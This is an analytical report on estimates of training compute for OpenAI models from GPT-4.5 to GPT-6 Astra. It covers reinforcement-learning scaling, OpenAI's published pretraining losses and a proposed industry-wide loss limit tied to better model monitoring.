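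These figures measure what a data centre could do if its owner used all of it for one model. Transformer quotes You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. Using nearly half its chips on one model for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. He did not expect anyone to pretrain a model with 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

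## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 break the sequence (late 2024 to 2025)

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and neither fits the rule of 100 times more training compute per generation. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less training compute than the model before it. OpenAI did not publish total training compute for either model, so both comparisons rely on outside estimates and a few remarks by staff.

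### GPT-4.5 as half a generation

OpenAI called GPT‑4.5 its largest model yet in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) and wrote that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities," but did not say how many orders of magnitude GPT‑4.5 represented. OpenAI also declined to give the model's size or the computing resources behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025).

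Staff said more about the training run in a company podcast, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes in his notes. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. A speaker on the podcast also said that OpenAI treated each major GPT number as a 100x increment. By that convention, half a version number means 10x, because 100x is two orders of magnitude and 10x is one.

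Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, read the numbering the same way. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes him as writing that the model "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". By Epoch AI's totals, training compute grew a little over 8x from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and again from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which roughly fits this reading.

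The first version of GPT-4.5's system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model, also mentioned a factor of ten, but more confusingly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* quotes it as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, this means GPT-4.5 could match GPT-4's performance with a tenth of the compute, which is an algorithmic gain. If OpenAI had also used ten times as much compute, GPT-4.5 would have had 100 times GPT-4's effective compute. In the same sentence, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that the updated card omitted this description.

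### Estimates of its training compute

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's. Epoch AI had no training details for GPT-4.5, so it inferred the figure from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. If the GPT-4.5 figure is five times too low, the true total would be 3.2e26 FLOP.

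For a later study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI started from hardware because it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and schedule than about its FLOP. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, lasting 90 to 165 days. At 1e15 operations a second per chip and an assumed 40% utilisation, the low ends of these ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.7e26. Tootoonchian's remark about several clusters suggests that chips at other sites may also have contributed.

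Another analyst assumed 100,000 H100s running for three months at the same utilisation and estimated about 3e26 FLOP. The analyst saw a hint in the launch video that OpenAI had trained with 8-bit numbers, in which case the same chips could have performed 6e26 FLOP.

Lambert guessed that GPT-4.5 had five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and twice as much data, and multiplied the two to get a 10x increase in training compute. But the compute formula uses only active parameters, and his figures for those are about 600 billion for GPT-4.5 and 200 billion for GPT-4. Tripling the active parameters and doubling the data gives a 6x increase.

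| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (Epoch AI) | 6.4e25 | 3.0x | 0.5 |
| Hardware, low values (Epoch AI) | 1.2e26 | 5.9x | 0.8 |
| Lambert's guess; Karpathy's statement | 2.1e26 | 10x | 1.0 |
| 100,000 H100s for three months, 16-bit | 3e26 | 14x | 1.2 |
| Hardware, high values (Epoch AI) | 5.7e26 | 27x | 1.4 |
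| 100,000 H100s for three months, 8-bit | 6e26 | 29x | 1.5 |

GPT-4.5 could therefore have used 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4, and uncertainty in GPT-4's own total widens that range. The benchmark-based figure deserves the least weight because it would be too low if GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently. The hardware estimates and the staff's stated aim are both near one order of magnitude.

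### Whether the gain was on trend

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
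| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and it answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, was well ahead of GPT-4.5 on maths and bug fixing.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, Trevor Chow asked what a larger pretraining run should have achieved by itself. He related benchmark scores to pretraining compute across the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out within eight months, he assumed that Meta's methods had barely changed between them. He then extended the trend to GPT-4.5, assuming that it used ten times the 2.5e25 FLOP he estimated for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored in line with the trend or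 above it.

The extrapolation covers about 0.8 orders of magnitude beyond Llama 3.1 405B, which is short for this field. Chow also extrapolated from GPT-4's own scores and got very similar results. That version used a 160-fold increase in effective compute, which combined the tenfold increase in compute with an assumed efficiency gain of 4x a year over two years.

Both versions assume that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. If it actually used 27 times as much, the trend would predict higher scores, and GPT-4.5 would look less impressive. A commenter raised a harder problem, which is that post-training had become more effective since GPT-4 and perhaps more focused on these tests. Without access to the base models, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from pretraining.

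A rough check with GPQA supports Chow. Denain's 2025 analysis associated a tenfold increase in compute with a gain of about 12 points on the hardest part of that test. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 2.1e26, that was 4 to 21 times as much, which predicts a gain of 7 to 16 points. The actual gain was 18 points. According to Willison, both models have a training cut-off of October 2023, so more recent text doesn't explain the difference.

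The improvement over the original GPT-4 of March 2023 was larger still. One defender of pretraining pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high on SWE-bench. A sceptic replied that OpenAI had improved its post-training in the meantime, and that GPT-4 had amazed people on release in a way that GPT-4.5 did not. He also argued that loss can stay on trend while usefulness stalls. A model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of new nursery rhymes would keep getting better at prediction, but would soon stop learning anything useful. In his view, GPT-4 had already learned from most of the best available text, so a further tenfold increase might mostly add text as unhelpful as the nursery rhymes. OpenAI's staff gave some support to the worry about data when they said on the podcast that GPT-4.5 was the first model for which data, in some respects, limited them more than compute.

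Users often struggled to notice the difference with GPT-4.5. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to, and recalled the same trouble when first comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. He then ran a public poll on pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and voters preferred GPT-4o in four of five rounds. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o 57 to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question.

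GPT-4.5 compared worst with smaller models from the same period. On a programming test run by the developer Paul Gauthier, it scored 45%, against 60% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 48% for DeepSeek V3. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an earlier Claude Sonnet and considered this "a big disaster".

GPT-4.5 was also expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. Interconnects pointed out that GPT-4 had cost nearly as much at launch, at up to $60 and $120, and that OpenAI had since cut prices about tenfold with smaller models. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and by Chow's account it announced the model's withdrawal a month and a half later.

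These judgements use different baselines, so they conflict less than they seem to. Chow's comparison tests whether more pretraining compute still helps, and it probably does. Customers compared GPT-4.5 with the other models they could buy, which by 2025 included some that had improved as much by cheaper methods. The time between releases also affected how large the step felt. GPT-4 came out less than four months after GPT-3.5, while GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, following several improved versions.

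### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. The model that OpenAI eventually released as GPT-5 used a smaller pretraining run and much more reinforcement learning.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September of that year, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, they learned how to use far more post-training compute productively. Epoch AI estimates that tripling it became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and that the new techniques could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. It illustrates the saving with round numbers:

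| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same performance with reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls by a factor of nine, almost one order of magnitude. In the first row, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs $4 million. If both help about equally, a developer with a limited budget would increase post-training first.

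The figures are illustrative. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. That is well above the $200 million in the example. Epoch AI also warns that the estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

The saving explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too long. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model because the model has to generate its own practice answers. It also needs carefully designed tasks, which were in short supply. OpenAI was under pressure to release soon because Anthropic was beating it at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since at least November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve,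 though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

If GPT-4.5 used 2.1e26 FLOP and GPT-5 used a ninth as much, GPT-5's total would be about 2.3e25, hardly more than GPT-4's. The inputs are round numbers, so this estimate is too rough to take literally, but it is in line with other models of the period. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Under the hundredfold rule, GPT-5 should have used 2.1e27 FLOP.

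One analyst described how a small GPT-5 could still have been expensive to train. In this scenario, the model has 250 billion active parameters and is pretrained on 300 trillion tokens, far more than its size calls for, and reinforcement learning then uses as much chip time as pretraining. Pretraining alone would take 4.5e26 FLOP, and the whole run would cost about $1 billion. The analyst considered that many tokens unlikely, but possible if OpenAI repeated its text several times. Epoch AI's reading is more plausible, but it is an inference from the market and GPT-5's apparent size.

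The name GPT-5 was easier to justify by capability than by training compute. Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using tests that mattered at the time of each release, and found dramatic improvements both times. A forecaster who had predicted a large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been right, even if they had wrongly assumed a hundredfold increase in compute.

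### What the final training run leaves out

A smaller final training run does not mean that OpenAI used less compute to develop GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's projections that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of this pays for experiments and models that OpenAI never releases. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's hardware ranges for GPT-4.5 imply that its training run cost $130 million to $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the 2024 spending even at the high end.

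Synthetic data also makes a model's training compute hard to define. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from compute that its own total leaves out. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If GPT-5 learned from its output, one could argue for adding GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-5's. In Epoch AI's illustration, that would raise GPT-5's cost from $22 million to $224 million and remove the apparent decline. However, the same compute would then count towards every model that learned from GPT-4.5.

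Estimates based on pretraining tokens and parameters leave out reinforcement learning, which is part of the final run. Estimates based on chip time can be too high, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, and chips are less efficient at that than at learning from text. For developers using Nvidia's H800, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, an hour of reinforcement learning yields half as many FLOP as an hour of pretraining. If a developer spent equal chip time on both stages, reinforcement learning would contribute only a third of the total FLOP.

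Training totals exclude inference compute, which is the compute used to run the finished model. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2e11 operations for each token it generates. A 500-token answer therefore takes 1e14 FLOP, and an answer with 30 times as many tokens, because of added reasoning, takes 3e15. A service that gave 100 million of the longer answers a day would use 3e23 FLOP daily, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Two models with the same training compute can also get very different benchmark scores if one generates more reasoning, so Epoch AI did not try to infer training compute for o1 and other reasoning models from their scores.

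### Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's explanation assumes that reinforcement learning gives good returns. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), agreed that it had done so but argued that this was only because developers had started with so little of it.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on AIME problems against reinforcement learning compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

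The gain in log-odds was 2.77 for inference and 1.37 for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute but 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Similarly, 10 times more reinforcement learning compute gives about the same improvement as 3 times more inference compute, since the square root of 10 is about 3.

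Ord checked the pattern against later models. A chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows the AIME score rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. That is a gain of 0.76 in log-odds per order of magnitude, close to the 0.69 from the first chart. OpenAI used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's scores. On two other tests, o3 likewise needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5's scores. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not disclosed the amount for GPT-5, so this comparison is weak evidence.

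The compute needed for each further step depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer already does. The table applies Ord's reasoning to a model whose pretraining compute is fixed at 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

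By his rule, each row brings the same improvement, but the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9% to total training compute and the last multiplies it by nine. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected a further 10x or 100x to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and then an end to gains that need little extra compute.

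Ord also estimated how much reinforcement learning would match a full GPT generation. He inferred from earlier studies that 100 times more training compute was equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. Doubling the orders of magnitude for reinforcement learning gives six, or a 1,000,000x increase. Ord concluded that this was infeasible from Grok 4's level because it would take five years of the world's electricity.

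The millionfold figure is much less certain than the comparison between the two charts. One of its sources is the 2021 Hex study that Aschenbrenner also used. At that study's rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to only a 250-fold increase in inference. Doubling the exponent then gives 63,000x for reinforcement learning. A small change in the first conversion therefore changes the result by more than an order of magnitude.

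### Replies to Ord

The most important reply was that reinforcement learning raises the level at which a model's scores stop improving as it thinks for longer. GPT-4 could not match GPT-5 however long it ran, so treating training compute and inference compute as interchangeable understates what reinforcement learning achieves. Ord largely agreed. In an early comparison of two Claude models, he had found that reinforcement learning gave a modest direct boost and also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which helped much more. But he pointed out that the developer then has to pay for those tokens every time someone uses the model.

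Ord and a critic also disagreed about whether customers would cover that cost. The critic expected them to, because models that can do longer tasks are worth more. Ord replied that many people pay about $1 a day for AI and would not pay $1,000 for a thousandfold increase in inference, but he allowed that businesses might for work such as programming.

Another reader questioned Ord's explanation of the shallow slope. Ord had linked the slope to how little information reinforcement learning provides per FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth as much as predicting text does. But a constant disadvantage shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without flattening it. The curve flattens only if reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as training continues.

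Longer answers could have that effect. In DeepSeek's published training run for its R1 model, answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute needed for each step grows at that rate, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope. Developers could limit the effect by controlling answer length and improving the training tasks. The reader guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, instead of 1,000,000.

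Ord's figures also conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that tripling post-training compute is at least as good as tripling pretraining compute. His figures imply that tripling reinforcement learning compute is worth only about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4. Either estimate makes OpenAI's choice for GPT-5 sensible, since reinforcement learning still used so little compute. The estimates differ on what happens once it uses as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's charts are not enough to resolve that disagreement, because they cover only one maths test and omit absolute amounts of compute.

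### Expectations for GPT-6

Both sides expected the cheap phase to end soon. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million spent on reinforcement learning in its illustration would grow to match the $20 million spent on pretraining after four months and reach $2 billion after a year. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore judged that such growth could not last much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent this.

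Chow expected labs to return to larger pretraining runs because of the cost of serving customers. A larger model may need fewer reasoning tokens to reach the same answer, and at some point the savings exceed the cost of running the extra parameters. Pretraining also improves many abilities at once, whereas reinforcement learning in one area can damage others. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, agreed that pretraining was not finished and said it would resume once the returns on reasoning slowed.

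xAI had already tried a larger run. Epoch AI's list puts Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, 22 times GPT-4's total, and its successor Grok 4 used more again. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was still not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspected that xAI's methods had fallen behind.

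## Larger training runs and published loss figures (2026)

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after a training run that probably used several times as much compute as GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI had predicted this return to larger runs a year earlier. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, so outsiders could see for the first time how much of the company's progress came from better pretraining. It did not publish the models' training compute, so any estimate of how loss relates to compute depends on assumptions that can change the result by an order of magnitude.

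### GPT-6 Astra's training compute

The most widely quoted total for Astra is nearly 1e27 FLOP. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), Aatish Bhatia published this figure in the New York Times that October, using estimates by Epoch AI. Internazionale, an Italian magazine that translated the article, gives totals for GPT-1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that match Epoch AI's earlier figures. The total for GPT-2 has risen to 5e21 FLOP, more than two and a half times the earlier estimate. This widens the gap between GPT-1 and GPT-2 to 2.4 orders of magnitude but doesn't affect comparisons with GPT-4.

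The article also puts Astra's compute at more than 50 million times GPT-1's 1.8e19 FLOP, so the estimate must lie between 9e26 and 1e27 FLOP. That is 43 to 48 times GPT-4's 2.1e25, or 1.6 to 1.7 orders of magnitude more. Under the hundredfold rule, GPT-6 would have used four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, which is over 200 times the estimate for Astra. Transformer had written that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue the old trend.

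Training compute grew about 3x a year from GPT-4 to Astra. If OpenAI had kept to the low end of Epoch AI's trend of 4x to 5x a year, Astra would have taken about 2.6e27 FLOP. Astra's actual training run still used about twice as much compute as Grok 4's, and more than the highest estimate for GPT-4.5.

Public information about the hardware supports a total of this size. The compute cannot be calculated from parameters and tokens because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had used at least 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*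 quotes both men but once describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks. Each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so taking that description literally would overstate the compute by 1.9 orders of magnitude.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days, without citing a source, and estimates its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The table assumes 100,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.5e15 16-bit operations per second.

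| Length of run | Utilisation | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30% | 16-bit | 5.8e26 |
| 90 days | 40% | 16-bit | 7.8e26 |
| 120 days | 40% | 16-bit | 1.0e27 |
| 120 days | 50% | 16-bit | 1.3e27 |
| 120 days | 40% | 8-bit | 2.1e27 |

The middle rows are close to the published estimate, but they may not be independent evidence, because Epoch AI could have started from the same remarks by Huang and Brockman. The duration is plausible, since Artificial Analysis lists a knowledge cut-off of April 2026, four to five months before the release. A large share of reinforcement learning would lower the total, because chips are less efficient at it. If reinforcement learning took half the chip time at half the utilisation, the 16-bit figures for 40% utilisation would fall by a quarter.

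Huang expects OpenAI to train its next model on 400,000 GPUs, which Infobae estimates would draw about 1.2 GW. That is four times as many GPUs as Astra used. If they are the same chips and run for as long, they would perform about 4e27 FLOP, or 170 to 190 times GPT-4's total. That would exceed the hundredfold increase that many people expected of GPT-5. Huang gave no date for the run.

### Astra's test results

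A forecaster who expected each new GPT number to bring a large improvement would have been nearly right about Astra's abilities but wrong about its compute by more than two orders of magnitude. Lee gives Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 16 points above GPT-5, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two models came out 13 months apart, so the gain is about 15 points a year, close to the index's trend of 14 since late 2024. Under the index's formula, the 16-point gain raises the expected score on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, from 59% to about 84%.

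More compute did not put Astra ahead in every area. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model on either benchmark.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, show why a score shouldn't be attributed to training compute alone. Patel reports in *ChatGPT Astra Explained* that the model scored 62.7% with a standard test setup and 99.9% with a newer one adapted to the provider. Both scores come from the same model, so its training compute can't explain any of the difference, which is 6.4 in log-odds. On a test such as AgentBench, where ten times more compute adds about 1 to the log-odds, a gain of that size would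 correspond to more than six orders of magnitude of compute.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test that depends less on the setup. It uses 37 benchmarks of what a model can do without first reasoning in writing, and most allow only a single pass through the network. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. It was also much better at multi-step reasoning, such as following a chain of references. Longer written reasoning can't explain these gains, which suggests that pretraining had improved, although post-training can also change a model's immediate answers. Because ten benchmarks were near their maximum, the S-shaped curve no longer fitted well, and the estimate of how long a task Astra could do without written reasoning was only rough.

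### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post charts the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models on a collection of the company's code excluded from their training data. OpenAI had used a similar collection to predict GPT-4's loss in 2023.

Pachocki reports the loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and its inverse is the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token.

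| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

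A seemingly small rise, from 40% to 47%, can accompany such a change in ability because it compounds over a long text. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, the total loss falls from 91 to 76, so the later model assigns the whole passage a probability e^15, or about 3 million, times as high.

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that after the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks pretraining research could see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027. His chart shows losses falling much faster in 2026 than before. He attributes most of the faster decline to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

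Pachocki argues that loss will remain informative after today's benchmarks have become too easy, as those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had by the time of GPT-4. This is an advantage over most tests. But OpenAI could match losses to abilities only afterwards, and Pachocki accepts that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. He does not know what a model with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 will be able to do, so he forecasts only that something important will appear in that range.

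In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) accepted Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubted that it proved falling loss had caused the new abilities. Nearly everything about these models improves over time, so loss would fall as new abilities appeared even if something else had produced them.

### The flat stretch after GPT-4

By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception in that period, with a lower loss. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2, an updated Astra, had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

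The result agrees with the estimate that GPT-5 took hardly more compute than GPT-4, but it is harder to reconcile with steady algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, better pretraining methods should have multiplied effective compute by more than 20 in almost three years, even without more FLOP, and the loss should have fallen noticeably.

The flat stretch may have occurred because OpenAI pretrained few new models in that time. An independent analyst thinks the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, released in 2024, probably also became the basis of o3 and GPT-5.1. If so, the chart would show one old model several times under new names, and the flat stretch would be weak evidence of how fast methods were improving. The analyst also thinks this model was much smaller than ideal for its compute, which would have made it cheaper to serve but raised its loss.

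OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also hide progress. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and the one for GPT-4o has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 900 with the new one, and two equally good models each have a total loss of 910 on it. The older model's loss per token is 0.91 and the newer one's is 1.01. If OpenAI did not correct for this, a newer model with the same loss per token as GPT-4 would be better than GPT-4.

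Dividing the total loss by the file's size in bytes avoids the problem. If the file is 3,500 bytes long and each model's total loss is 910 nats, both models score 910 ÷ (3,500 × 0.693), or 0.375 bits per byte. The factor of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits.

Toby Ord, who had analysed the returns on reinforcement learning in 2025, worried that the shape of the whole chart might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out collection is small. Every model is tested on the same code, so random errors partly cancel when models are compared. This doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample, such as one that depends heavily on a programming library that newer models have seen much more often.

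A test made only of code is also biased, because developers can lower the loss by putting more code in the training data without making the model better at anything else. Pachocki considers the test a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and his chart starts with GPT-3.5.

### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. Before passing it, a developer would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The developers would then agree on the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no value for the first limit and no date.

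Unlike the compute thresholds in existing laws, a limit based on loss would also account for better pretraining methods, because they lower the loss. A METR staff member, speaking personally, preferred loss to raw compute for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, who had moved to METR since writing her biological anchors report, called loss a natural measure to track and set limits on.

The most serious weakness is that the measure ignores post-training. By OpenAI's own chart, if developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have allowed a model close to GPT-5.2, despite its much greater abilities. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, and he proposes using other measurements as well. Google DeepMind researchers quoted by PYMNTS added that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate. A model that correctly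 predicts the bugs in buggy code, for example, will have a low loss on that code.

Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers use different tokenizers and mixtures of training data. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, described as roughly comparable to the score of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before Astra. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte on other shared test sets.

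### Converting loss into compute

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as evidence for his title's claim but wanted to see training FLOP on that axis instead. A rough version is possible for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated. The calculation below is only an illustration, because two points can't show whether a curve fits.

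Assume that loss follows a power law with a minimum:

L = L_min + k × C^−α

where C is training compute, L_min is the lowest possible loss, and k and α are constants. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compute rose 8.1x and loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91. If the lowest possible loss is zero,

α = ln(0.99 ÷ 0.91) ÷ ln(8.1) ≈ 0.040

which is not far from Kaplan's 0.050. The increase in compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 is then (0.91 ÷ 0.76)^(1 ÷ 0.040), or about 90x.

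Zero is not a realistic minimum, and a higher one changes the answer considerably:

| Lowest possible loss | α | Compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute to go from 0.76 to 0.70 | Compute to go from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 90x | 8x | 16x |
| 0.50 | 0.085 | 200x | 22x | 70x |
| 0.65 | 0.128 | 800x | 460x | 25,000x |

The fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 therefore corresponds to between 1.9 and 2.9 orders of magnitude of compute. For the expected loss range of 0.68 to 0.70, the conversion is so uncertain that it is almost useless. Pachocki says that nobody knows the minimum loss for this collection of code, and that progress will appear to slow as models approach it, even though each small gain will mean more. His expectation that models will soon reach 0.70 is easier to believe if the minimum is well below 0.65.

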